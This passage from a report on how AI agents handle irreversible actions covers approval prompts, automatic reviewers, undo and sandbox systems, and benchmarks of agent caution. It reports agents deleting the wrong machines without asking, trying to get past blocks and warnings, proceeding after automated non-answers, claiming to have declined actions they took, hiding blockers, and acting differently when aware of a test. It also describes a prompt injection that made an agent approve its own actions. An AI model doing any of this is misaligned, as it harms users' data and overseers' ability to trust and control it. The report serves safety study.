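| 50% | **0.495** | 0.480 | 0.445 | 0.376 |

When the user errs 10% of the time, one confirmation is best. It cuts the chance that the robot does the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%. A second confirmation would cut it to about 0.1%, but she would contradict herself in 27% of rounds instead of 18%, and every round would take longer. If she errs half the time, her answers carry no information, so asking again only wastes time.

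The model treats her mistakes as independent, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Someone who clicks "yes" out of habit will usually click it again, and then the second question takes time without catching the mistake. The second question is more likely to help if it shows her something new, such as a list of the files the assistant is about to delete.

Heitzig and Potham mention another reason for their robot to ask before carrying out an irreversible order. Until it acts, the person can still choose either outcome, so a robot that values her power gains a little by delaying. They expect it to obey eventually, because otherwise she could never get what she asked for. But the formula above counts only her present power. A robot that also counted her future power could have an incentive to ask more often than is useful to her.

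### When people stop reading the questions

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and a later count found 97%. These figures don't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were presumably fine.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw it early in a session, compared with about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more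 requests.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace approval requests with an automatic check. But even if people protecting their own work caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half.

If Maya caught only 13.6% of unwanted steps, asking her about the folder of letters would lead to a loss of about 11.6, more than the loss of 10 from deleting it without asking. A reflexive click takes less of her time than a considered answer, so $c$ would fall too, but even if $c$ were zero, the loss from asking would only fall to 8.6.

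Small questions can also make her worse at answering important ones. Suppose the assistant asks her about fifty minor steps and then about the notice letter, which has a one in ten chance of being a mistake that would cost her 2,000. If the fifty questions lower her chance of catching the mistake from 17% to 5%, they cost her $0.12 \times 0.1 \times 2{,}000 = 24$ on average. An assistant that works out the cost of each question separately leaves out this loss.

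Many people turn the questions off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise reversible work, but it is less useful when an agent can delete 48,218 files in under two minutes.

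The same study suggests that assistants could ask far fewer questions. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would ask once every 125 actions. But Claude classified the actions, judging each on its own, and nearly half were in software engineering, where undoing things is unusually easy. An assistant arranging a move probably takes irreversible steps more often.

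### What current agents ask about

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a web-browsing agent, built at Microsoft, that asks for the user's approval before some actions but not others. Its developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls without asking because scrolling never is. Clicking a button may be irreversible, since it could open a menu or make a purchase. A second language model therefore checks each such click and decides whether the user should approve it.

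Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. Six thought it didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping basket. Two thought the number of questions was about right, and two would have accepted more so that the system wouldn't do anything important without asking. Several wanted it to ask about payments, emails and subscriptions. Four wanted a third answer besides yes and no, so they could tell the agent to do something different.

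The complaint about the basket makes sense because Magentic-UI sorts actions mainly by whether they can be undone, which is a poor guide to how likely the user is to object or how much she would lose. If Maya has just told her assistant to upload her signed contract to the letting agent's website, she almost certainly wants the upload even though it is irreversible, so asking again wastes her attention.

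Asking for approval protects the user only if the agent can't approve its own actions. Mozannar and colleagues also tested Magentic-UI in 24 situations designed to trick it into harmful actions, and none succeeded with its protections on. Approval was only one of those protections. The agent also ran in isolated containers and used a browser without the user's passwords. When the researchers turned the protections off, hidden instructions on web pages got the agent to log into its own control page and approve its own actions.

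Claude Code now asks users for approval less often. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which another model reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic extended this to most Claude apps in late October. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review. The reviewer checks most other actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, unless the user has authorised them. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for approval.

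The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into agreeing. In one case from the company's records, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project), and Claude tried to delete them from a shared server. The reviewer would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

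The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. It did a little worse on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, missing 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If a reviewer for Maya's assistant missed 17% of unwanted deletions, the expected loss for the folder would be about 1.70, not counting false alarms. That is far lower than the expected loss from asking someone who has stopped reading the requests, and slightly higher than that from making a copy.

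Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

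A simple program can catch some mistakes without a person or a second model. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested one that checks commands before they run. Among 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones, usually in under three milliseconds. Althoubi also compared ways for an agent to specify where to edit a file. When the agent gave line numbers and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit silently damaged 99.1% of files. When the agent quoted the exact text to replace, the edit never went in the wrong place, though under disturbed conditions it usually failed and the agent had to try again.

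A check like this can show whether a command will run as written, but not whether it does what Maya wants, so a valid command to delete the wrong folder would pass.

### From drafts to transactions

Most people already use simple ways to make actions undoable. A draft lets Maya read the notice letter before it goes out. A one-hour delay after the "send" command gives her time to change her mind, and archiving an email removes it from her inbox but keeps it available. Researchers have tried to build the same protection into the software that carries out an agent's actions.

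Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed that people should judge an agent's results instead of approving its actions in advance. They thought it was often easier to see whether something had turned out right than to check a command. Their system tries to provide an undo for each action in one of two ways:

- *Reversal* pairs the action with a second action that cancels it, such as deleting a message the agent posted. A language model can write the cancelling action.
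- *Versioning* keeps the earlier state. A database holds the changes as provisional until the user accepts them, and Git keeps earlier copies of files.

Versioning is more reliable but takes more storage or makes other users wait. Reversal uses fewer resources, but Patil and colleagues accept that an undo written by a model is not guaranteed to work. The system records whether each undo worked, so a model should get each one wrong at most once. One failure may be acceptable for chat messages, but it may not be when the action affects Maya's only laptop. Developers who need a guarantee can limit the agent to undo actions they have written themselves.

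Some services offer no undo, so the system has to supply one. Before deleting an email, for example, it can save a copy on the user's own machine. For actions that can't be undone, GoEX limits the damage by restricting access, for instance by letting the agent read email but not send it.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two later systems that handle whole tasks. SagaLLM prepares a repair for each step when it plans the task, and runs the repairs in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS groups steps into small batches and keeps a list of what it has done, so that a separate undo agent can work backwards through the list. *POLAR* objects that nobody can inspect the recovery path before the agent acts, so people discover a faulty one only when they need it.

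*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) postpones the real effects instead. The agent works on a temporary copy of the user's files, and the system holds messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox. When the agent finishes, the system checks everything together, then either applies the file changes and sends the messages or discards both. In Maya's case, the assistant could prepare the notice letter, the van booking and the folder deletions, and none would take effect until the whole set passed the check.

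The researchers tested Cordon on 45 office and programming tasks, each containing a harmful step. An ordinary agent carried out the harmful step every time. Checks modelled on existing safeguards stopped it in 14 tasks, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. The researchers designed both the tasks and the rules that Cordon enforced, so the perfect score is unlikely to carry over to new kinds of harm. On ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

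One of Cordon's rules stops a task that would delete an unusually large number of files. Such a rule might well have saved the developer's 48,218 files, because it works even when the agent misidentifies the files.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent act for real and takes frequent snapshots of its files and running programs. For outside services, which the system can't copy, it records how to reverse each change. Before the agent deletes a row from a remote database, for example, the system saves the row so that it can put it back. Going back to a snapshot then restores the local files and reverses the remote changes together. The system added only 1% to 3% to the time taken by system and database administration tasks.

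So far, their prototype can reverse remote changes only in databases. Somebody would have to write separate undo rules for every other service that Maya's assistant uses, such as a travel site or a letting agent.

Restoring files can also leave the agent's notes out of date. If the assistant cancels a van booking but its notes still list the van as booked, it will plan as if it still had the van. Zhai and colleagues point out that erasing the notes is always possible, because an agent's memory of a task is only text. But an agent that forgets a failed attempt may repeat it. Planarian therefore keeps the notes and adds a message about what has changed. *AgentRewind* (2026) rewinds the notes along with the files but keeps a separate record of earlier attempts.

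### Where undo fails

A restored folder can look complete when it isn't. Chen and colleagues compared Cordon with Git's restore command on five tasks in which an agent had made a mess. After Git's command, a median of 73 differences from the original files remained, and the agent could not continue its work in any of 15 trials. The command had left the agent's new files in place because Git tracks only files that have been added to it. A stronger pair of Git commands removed those files, but the agent still could not continue in three trials because Git had not restored the files' access permissions. Cordon restored everything in all 15 trials, typically in about four milliseconds.

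A backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. The developer who lost his files in September reported that Git's stored copies were lost too. That fits the way Git works, since it keeps its list of file names separately from their contents. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review partly because version control allows people to inspect the changes later, but that reason holds only while the version history is intact.

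Holding Maya's letter in Cordon's outbox protects her only until it is sent, but this is more useful than sending a correction afterwards, because no undo can make the landlord forget a letter he has read.

Other people may also have acted on the change. Planarian's guarantee holds only if nobody else alters the part of the remote service the agent is using. That is a reasonable assumption for a private database, but a landlord's list of available flats is open to everyone. If the landlord has promised Maya's flat to a new tenant, putting the old entry back gives two people a claim to it.

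### Deadlines, final steps and long tasks

Asking takes time, and the delay can do more harm than the interruption. Suppose it is the evening of 30 June, the last day to give notice on Maya's lease, and she isn't answering her phone. Sending a notice letter she doesn't want would cost her 2,000, and missing the deadline when she does want to leave would cost her 3,000. On expected cost alone, the assistant should send the letter unless it is more than 60% sure that she doesn't want it sent.

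Many people would rightly be uncomfortable with an assistant giving up their home based on a calculation like that. Asking earlier avoids most of the difficulty. In mid-June, the assistant could ask Maya whether to send the letter on the 30th if it hasn't heard from her by then. She would then decide for herself what happens if she doesn't reply.

Some tasks have to end with an irreversible step. A letter of notice has no effect until the landlord receives it. If Maya is giving her laptop to a stranger, moving her files to the trash leaves her bank statements where the new owner can find them. Planarian rejects any request to an outside service that it can't reverse, and an assistant that followed this rule everywhere could never give notice for her. An assistant should instead do all the reversible work first: write the letter, copy the files, and open a few of the copies to make sure they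 work. It can then ask her once, just before the final step, when she can see everything that depends on her answer.

Long tasks are harder to judge because small steps can add up to a large one. Suppose the assistant takes 40 steps towards the move, each with an expected cost of 0.50 if it acts without asking. A question costs 3, so if the assistant considers each step separately, it never asks. The steps cost 20 in total, and a single question about the whole plan might have avoided most of that. The steps also tend to go wrong together. If Maya's job falls through, she will want to undo the van booking, the redirected post, the cancelled broadband and the surrendered parking permit all at once. With ten such steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being undone successfully, she has about a 60% chance of getting everything back.

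Routine steps that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and sends the summary to a team chat, which can expose the key. Maya's assistant could expose her financial details in the same way by reading her bank statements, summarising her finances, and including the summary in an enquiry to ten landlords. A check on each action separately would probably allow all three steps. Cordon records which results came from which earlier ones, so it can trace the message back to the statements.

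People supervise long tasks less closely than short ones. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step slows the work and becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. In *Cordon*, asking for approval in every task raised the average time from about 26 seconds to 31, and a real user who was away would have taken far longer to answer.

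Questions about a plan get more attention than questions about a step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users probably reject some plans because they want changes, not because they spotted a danger, but the rejections still suggest that people read plans. In Magentic-UI's study, participants often edited the plan before letting the agent start. In a separate test, a language model played a user who had extra information about each task. With this simulated user, the share of tasks completed rose from 30% to 52%, though the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user also commented on plans and answered when the agent had no answer.

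Approving a plan doesn't mean approving every action taken to carry it out. Mozannar and colleagues noticed that their agent often did more within a step than the plan described, and Anthropic's reviewer made most of its mistakes by treating a general instruction as permission for a particular act it didn't cover. If Maya approves "clear the laptop and arrange the van", she has agreed to the van and an empty laptop, but not to losing the only copy of her tax records. The assistant still needs to copy the records or ask her about them specifically.

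## How is this behaviour tested, and how do current assistants score?

An agent can avoid damaging a user's files by never touching them, so a test that only counts damage favours an agent that does nothing. OpenAI therefore reports two scores for its destructive-actions test. The testers put a user's changes and data in the agent's workspace, where the agent could easily overwrite them while doing its task. The avoidance score is the share of runs in which the agent left them intact. The combined score is the share in which it also completed the task correctly.

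| Model | Left the user's work intact | Left it intact and finished the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, overwrote the user's work in 17% of runs, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The two have the same combined score because Sol finished 53% of the tasks in which it left the user's work alone, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5.

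The combined score treats a run that destroyed something the same as one that merely failed, but destruction is worse for the user. If Maya's assistant fails to clear her laptop, she can ask again tomorrow. Suppose she values a finished task at 10 and an overwritten file at -100. If only tasks finished without damage count as gains, she would on average gain 4.4 and lose 12 per task with GPT-5.5, and gain 4.4 and lose 17 with Sol, so she would be better off with no assistant. OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the losses in ordinary work should be much smaller, but the example shows why the avoidance score matters even when the combined score hasn't changed.

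OpenAI doesn't state whether GPT-5.5 still had the extra cautionary instructions in its prompt when it scored 0.88. If it did, removing those instructions may explain part of the drop. The test also resembles the training with conflicting edits that OpenAI gave an earlier model, so a high score is weaker evidence about kinds of damage that such training doesn't cover.

### Asking before payments and messages

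A separate test checks whether a model that is operating a computer asks for confirmation when the policy in its prompt requires it.

| Kind of action | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes messages | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| General | 0.94 | 0.93 |

These scores are high, though 0.98 on payments still means the model fails to ask in about one case in fifty. A model that asked before every click would presumably score 1.00 on all of them, so high scores don't rule out needless asking. OpenAI regards needless asking as a fault, and has built a test environment around agents that avoid a clear task by asking for permission that no policy requires. But it uses the environment to test whether a second model can detect this behaviour by reading the agent's reasoning, not to measure how often agents do it.

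An agent can also ask for permission and then act without waiting for the answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which it could attack targets outside its task. OpenAI reports that Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it knew the replies were automated. A test that checks only whether the agent asked would not detect this failure. If Maya's assistant asks whether to send her notice letter and gets an out-of-office reply, it has to treat that as no answer.

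### Tempting an assistant at work

For Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI built a broader test in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging, web browsing and sales tools. The tasks have ambiguous instructions, similarly named files and accounts, and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, which sets out when the model must stop and get the user's approval. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended badly.

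| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Private data sent out | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action, such as data loss | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without a confirmation policy, Sol made an unauthorised transaction in more than a third of the tasks that tested for one. Adding the policy prevented about four fifths of those transactions. Astra improved much less because it already did better overall without a policy than Sol did with one. A company that forgets to write a confirmation policy for its assistant therefore takes a much smaller risk if it builds on Astra than if it builds on Sol.

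Spending money without permission is Astra's most common failure when it has no policy, and is still nearly as common as leaking data when it has one. It happened in 4.3% of these deliberately confusing tasks. Booking Maya's van could easily become such a task if, for instance, she had two saved cards and had said one was only for emergencies.

The zeros for destructive actions are encouraging but don't prove that Astra never destroys anything. If OpenAI ran 300 tasks where a destructive action was possible, a model that took one 1% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of scoring zero. The results also lack the second score that made the older test informative. OpenAI reports how often each model did something wrong, but not how often it finished the task or how many questions it asked, so some of Astra's advantage could come from doing less. This probably isn't the whole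 explanation, because Astra has strong results on other work.

A related test measures what an agent does after something stops it. In one version, a second model blocks a command that it judges unsafe. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again, and Astra never did. In another version, the software itself gives a warning or an access error. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but the difference between the two versions matters for someone like Maya. Few landlords' websites have a second model checking an agent's commands, so an ordinary warning such as "this cannot be undone" may be the only safeguard against a mistake by her assistant.

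OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception". Such an omission can close an option even when the assistant has destroyed nothing. If a backup of Maya's laptop fails and the assistant doesn't report it, she may give the laptop away believing that she has a copy of her files.

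Comparisons with other companies' models are harder to find. OpenAI reported that in an evaluation of this type, Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These figures imply that the Claude model had about 43% as many unintended outcomes as Sol. The table above implies an 82% reduction from Sol to Astra, not 89%, so OpenAI probably used another version of the test or other settings. A company's test of a rival's model is also weak evidence, since the company chose the tasks and could have trained its own model on similar ones.

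### Knowing when to stop

Academic benchmarks compare more companies, though on older models. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but the agent should go ahead with one, while a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. The change might be a missing detail in the request, two records that contradict each other, or a tool that has stopped working. An agent passes the pair only if it gets both right.

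This design gives no credit for inaction, since an agent that always refuses fails every pair, as does one that always acts. An agent that ignored the content and acted at random with probability $p$ would pass a pair with probability

$$p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

so anything well above 25% shows some ability to tell the two situations apart.

| Model | Acted correctly when it should (%) | Held back correctly when it should (%) | Both (%) |
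|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are effectively tied but behave noticeably differently. The Gemini model gets more done but more often goes ahead when it shouldn't. The Claude model is the only one of the 17 that was better at holding back than at acting. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, passed 52.5% of pairs. The study included no models from the GPT-6 generation, and Astra's results elsewhere suggest it would do better.

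Being good at tasks didn't make a model good at stopping. If anything, a model that completed the "go ahead" task was slightly less likely to hold back on the paired task. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by holding back more accurately, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at holding back.

The failures that matter most for a user's options are those where the agent acts before noticing a problem. In one task, the user wants a flight cancelled and another booked, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven of the 17 models cancelled the flight before pointing this out. The same failure would occur if Maya asked for a larger van and her assistant cancelled her existing booking before checking that a larger one was available. In 115 runs (2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back), the agent carried out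 the action or delivered the result anyway, then reported that it had declined. On tasks that involved changing something, GPT-5.1 did this in about a tenth of the runs where it should have held back.

More often, agents carried on after a tool had returned information that revealed the problem. This happened in 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem appeared only after the agent had started work. Three models tried to make a five-million-dollar bank transfer, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them.

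Liu and colleagues also compared tasks that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, with tasks that only ask for information. Models held back correctly at about the same rate in both (58.5% and 61.8%). The researchers conclude that agents don't become more careful when a mistake could have irreversible effects. That seems a little stronger than the evidence supports, because the tasks that change something include both easily reversible and irreversible changes. Comparing permanently deleting a file with moving it to a trash folder would test the conclusion directly.

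The benchmark also gives no credit for a middle course between acting and asking. Suppose the assistant should have asked Maya which of two folders to delete, but instead copied both to a drive and deleted one. A program checks whether the assistant carried out the forbidden action, so it would fail just as if it had made no copy. This rule is reasonable for bank transfers, but it penalises a cautious approach that is often less trouble for the user than answering a question.

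### Leaving big decisions to the user

An assistant can also narrow a person's future by deciding for her. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how far chat assistants show six behaviours that they associate with human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through her actions. The most relevant behaviour is deferring important decisions to the user. In each of 500 messages, a simulated user asks the assistant to make a major life decision, promises to act on the answer, and gives a reason for not deciding herself, such as stress. The researchers added the reasons because the assistants in early trials always handed the decision back.

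Another language model, OpenAI's o3, graded each reply by starting at ten points and subtracting points for each listed fault. The average score for deferring decisions was 39.2%, and scores varied widely between companies.

| Company | Average score for deferring important decisions (%) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5 |
| Google | 42.5 |
| Meta | 30.3 |
| OpenAI | 26.1 |
| xAI | 17.8 |

Individual models' scores varied widely. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 48.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. Assistants typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway.

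It is doubtful whether that reply reduces the user's options. If Maya asks whether to take the job in the new city and the assistant recommends it, she can still turn the job down. She may also have asked because she wanted an opinion, and an assistant that refuses to give one isn't obviously respecting her more. The test is more convincing when the user has promised to follow the answer, because the recommendation is then close to being the decision. But it measures only single replies in a conversation, so an assistant that scores well by leaving every decision to Maya could still delete her syllabus. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as a ranking or as something to maximise.

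Their results for other behaviours also make it hard to call any company's assistants generally better at supporting choice. Anthropic's models scored highest overall and were the most likely to leave a decision to the user, but they scored lowest (25.1%) on a test of whether an assistant accepts a user's unusual values. In that test, an assistant loses points if, for example, it steers a user towards money when she cares more about palindromes.

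### Simulated users and model graders

In *HumanAgencyBench*, GPT-4.1 wrote the users' messages and scored them to decide which to keep. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, language models generated the environments and tasks, and GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, graded the agents' final replies. Using models this way makes large tests affordable, but the results depend partly on how accurately the simulating model portrays people and on what the grading model detects.

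Sturgeon and colleagues checked their grader, o3, more carefully than most. They had 468 people assess 900 of the replies, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The grader's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the other people was only 0.32. The grader did better than a single human judge mainly because people disagreed so much about what supports a user's agency. On deferring decisions, o3 and a Google model agreed almost perfectly (0.93), which shows that the models apply the written rule consistently but not that the rule is right. Having o3 grade its own replies doesn't seem to have distorted the ranking much, since three other graders put the models in nearly the same order.

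Liu and colleagues rely less on a grader for tasks that involve changing something, because an ordinary program checks the record of the agent's actions. They also asked three people to review a sample of 100 task pairs, and each judged between 94% and 98% of them well designed.

Small grading errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. To estimate how Astra would behave in real programming work, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model continue from there. One model simulated the tools' responses, and another looked for misconduct and flagged serious cases in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI counts an action as this serious if a reasonable user wouldn't expect it and would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without asking. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000, about 27 of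 each model's flags would be false alarms, leaving about 7 real cases for Astra and 46 for Sol. Random false alarms would make Astra look worse than it is and hide part of its improvement. Missed cases would make the totals too low, and a grader could miss more of Astra's if Astra's reasoning reveals less, as OpenAI found it does in general.

### From the test to real use

The same method had helped OpenAI anticipate a problem with the previous model. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI simulated its use inside the company and found that Sol was more likely to overstep, including by taking seriously objectionable actions. When staff began using Sol, monitoring of their real work showed an increase of similar size.

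In one case from that monitoring, a user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It stopped programs running on them and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might have been lost, and stopped when the user objected.

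The destructive-actions test would probably not have predicted Sol's mistake, which was to apply the user's approval for a deletion to the wrong machines. The test checks whether an assistant overwrites the user's changes while doing a correctly described task. A similar confusion about which files were which led to the developer's loss of 48,218 files. An assistant that had learned to leave planted edits alone could still clear the wrong laptop if Maya owned two.

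Astra's 34 flags amount to only 0.063% of tasks. But if every flag were correct, a user who gave Astra 1,000 tasks like those of OpenAI's staff would have a 47% chance of at least one serious incident. OpenAI warns that the figures don't directly measure safety outside the company, where people use the model for other things and may supervise it differently. The workplace test would overstate how often such actions occur, because its designers included many traps that an ordinary week at work wouldn't contain.

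A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. In the simulated programming tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so suspicion doesn't seem to explain the improvement. However, this check can only exclude cases where a model wrote down its suspicion. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in about half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence about the model either way.

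In tests of deletion, a model that thinks the files are fake may take extra care to impress a grader, or it may delete them freely because nobody will miss them. The test could therefore make the model look more or less careful than it is. Testers could reduce this uncertainty by replaying ordinary tasks from consenting users on copies of their real folders, which would contain few signs of a test.

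### Money, contracts and relationships

Most of these tests check whether an action was authorised. That is a good way to catch an assistant that exceeds its instructions, but people can also lose options through actions they approved. Maya might approve the refundable van without realising that it leaves her too little for the deposit on her flat. The assistant would still pass, because she authorised the transaction and no data was lost.

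Effects on contracts and relationships are harder still to test, because they depend on what other people do later. A test can record that the assistant messaged the landlord without permission, but it can't easily record that an authorised but curt message made him less willing to let Maya stay if her job falls through. Tests often use files partly because damage to them is easy to check, and an assistant that scores well on those tests may not have learned to protect a user's contracts or relationships.

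### A change-of-mind test

A second request from a simulated Maya could be used to test how many options an assistant leaves her, as well as to reward it in training. OpenAI comes closest to this in its tests of "dots", always-on agents that it built on Astra. In 49 trials, something changed while the agent was working, such as the user withdrawing a permission. The agent responded properly in 45, including all 17 in which a permission had explicitly changed. But an agent can stop when told to without having left the user able to go back. For example, it could stop as soon as Maya cancels her move, but have already erased her laptop an hour earlier.

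The change-of-mind test proposed here would take five steps:

1. Write a task for a simulated user, along with a hidden list of things she might want later, and estimate how likely she is to want each one.
2. Copy the starting situation, and have a separate helper program try to get each of those things for her.
3. Let the assistant under test do the task.
4. Draw a new goal from the hidden list, and have the same helper try to attain it from the situation the assistant left behind. Repeat this from fresh copies for the other goals.
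5. Compare the helper's success before and after.

Write $p(g)$ for the chance that the user will want goal $g$, $B_g$ for the helper's chance of attaining it before the assistant started, and $A_g$ for its chance afterwards. The share of her options that survive is then

$$K = \frac{\sum_g p(g)\,\min(A_g, B_g)}{\sum_g p(g)\,B_g}$$

Using the minimum means an assistant can't make up for losing a tax record by finding a cheaper hotel. Testers who want to measure how much an assistant enlarges users' options could count gains separately.

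Suppose Maya asks four assistants to wipe her laptop and book a van. Before they start, the helper would be certain to achieve any of three later goals. The invented figures below give the helper's chance of success afterwards if the assistant is no longer available.

| Later goal | Chance that she wants it | Erases everything, books the cheap van | Copies files to Maya's drive, erases, books the refundable van | Copies files to its own account, erases, books the refundable van | Does nothing |
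|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an old tax record | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Cancel the van without losing money | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Make sure no copy of some photographs exists | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Options kept, without the assistant** | | **0.30** | **0.96** | **0.30** | **1.00** |
| **Options kept, with the assistant** | | **0.30** | **0.96** | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| Task finished | | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
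| Extra money spent | | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The assistant that copies the files to its own account appears to preserve all of Maya's options as long as she can ask it for them. Once the assistant is gone, she can't open the tax record or delete the photographs, so she has kept no more options than if it had erased everything. The assistant that does nothing preserves every option but fails the task, so testers would need to report task completion alongside $K$, as OpenAI does in its destructive-actions test.

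They would also need to report how much money the assistant spends and how many questions it asks. The refundable van is worth its price when Maya has a 30% chance of cancelling, but at 5% it would raise $K$ by only 0.05 and cost her 80 pounds on average. A developer who looked at $K$ alone would favour an assistant that always pays for the refundable option, or one that protects every option by asking Maya about each file.

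Some tasks require losing an option. If Maya asks the assistant to give notice on her lease, any assistant that obeys will lower her chance of staying in the flat. For a fair comparison, testers should measure the assistant's $K$ against the highest $K$ anyone achieved while finishing the same task, not against 1. If she has clearly asked for something to be gone for good, testers should remove recovering it from the list of goals.

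The delay before the new goal matters as much as the goal. For example, a tax record in a trash folder can be recovered only until the folder empties. Testers could vary the delay with a simulated clock, as OpenAI already does when it gives its agents time budgets of up to a year.

The hidden list is the weakest part because whoever writes it decides which options count, and a language model is more likely to list tax records than a voice message from someone's grandmother. The helper's chances are also much easier to estimate for files and refunds than for anything that depends on another person, because how forgiving a simulated landlord is depends on the model that plays him. Developers could check both the list and the estimates by contacting real users a few months after a task and asking whether they had since wanted something they could no longer get. Their answers would also supply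 goals that nobody had thought to list.

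## What harm can an assistant do by preserving or enlarging its user's options?

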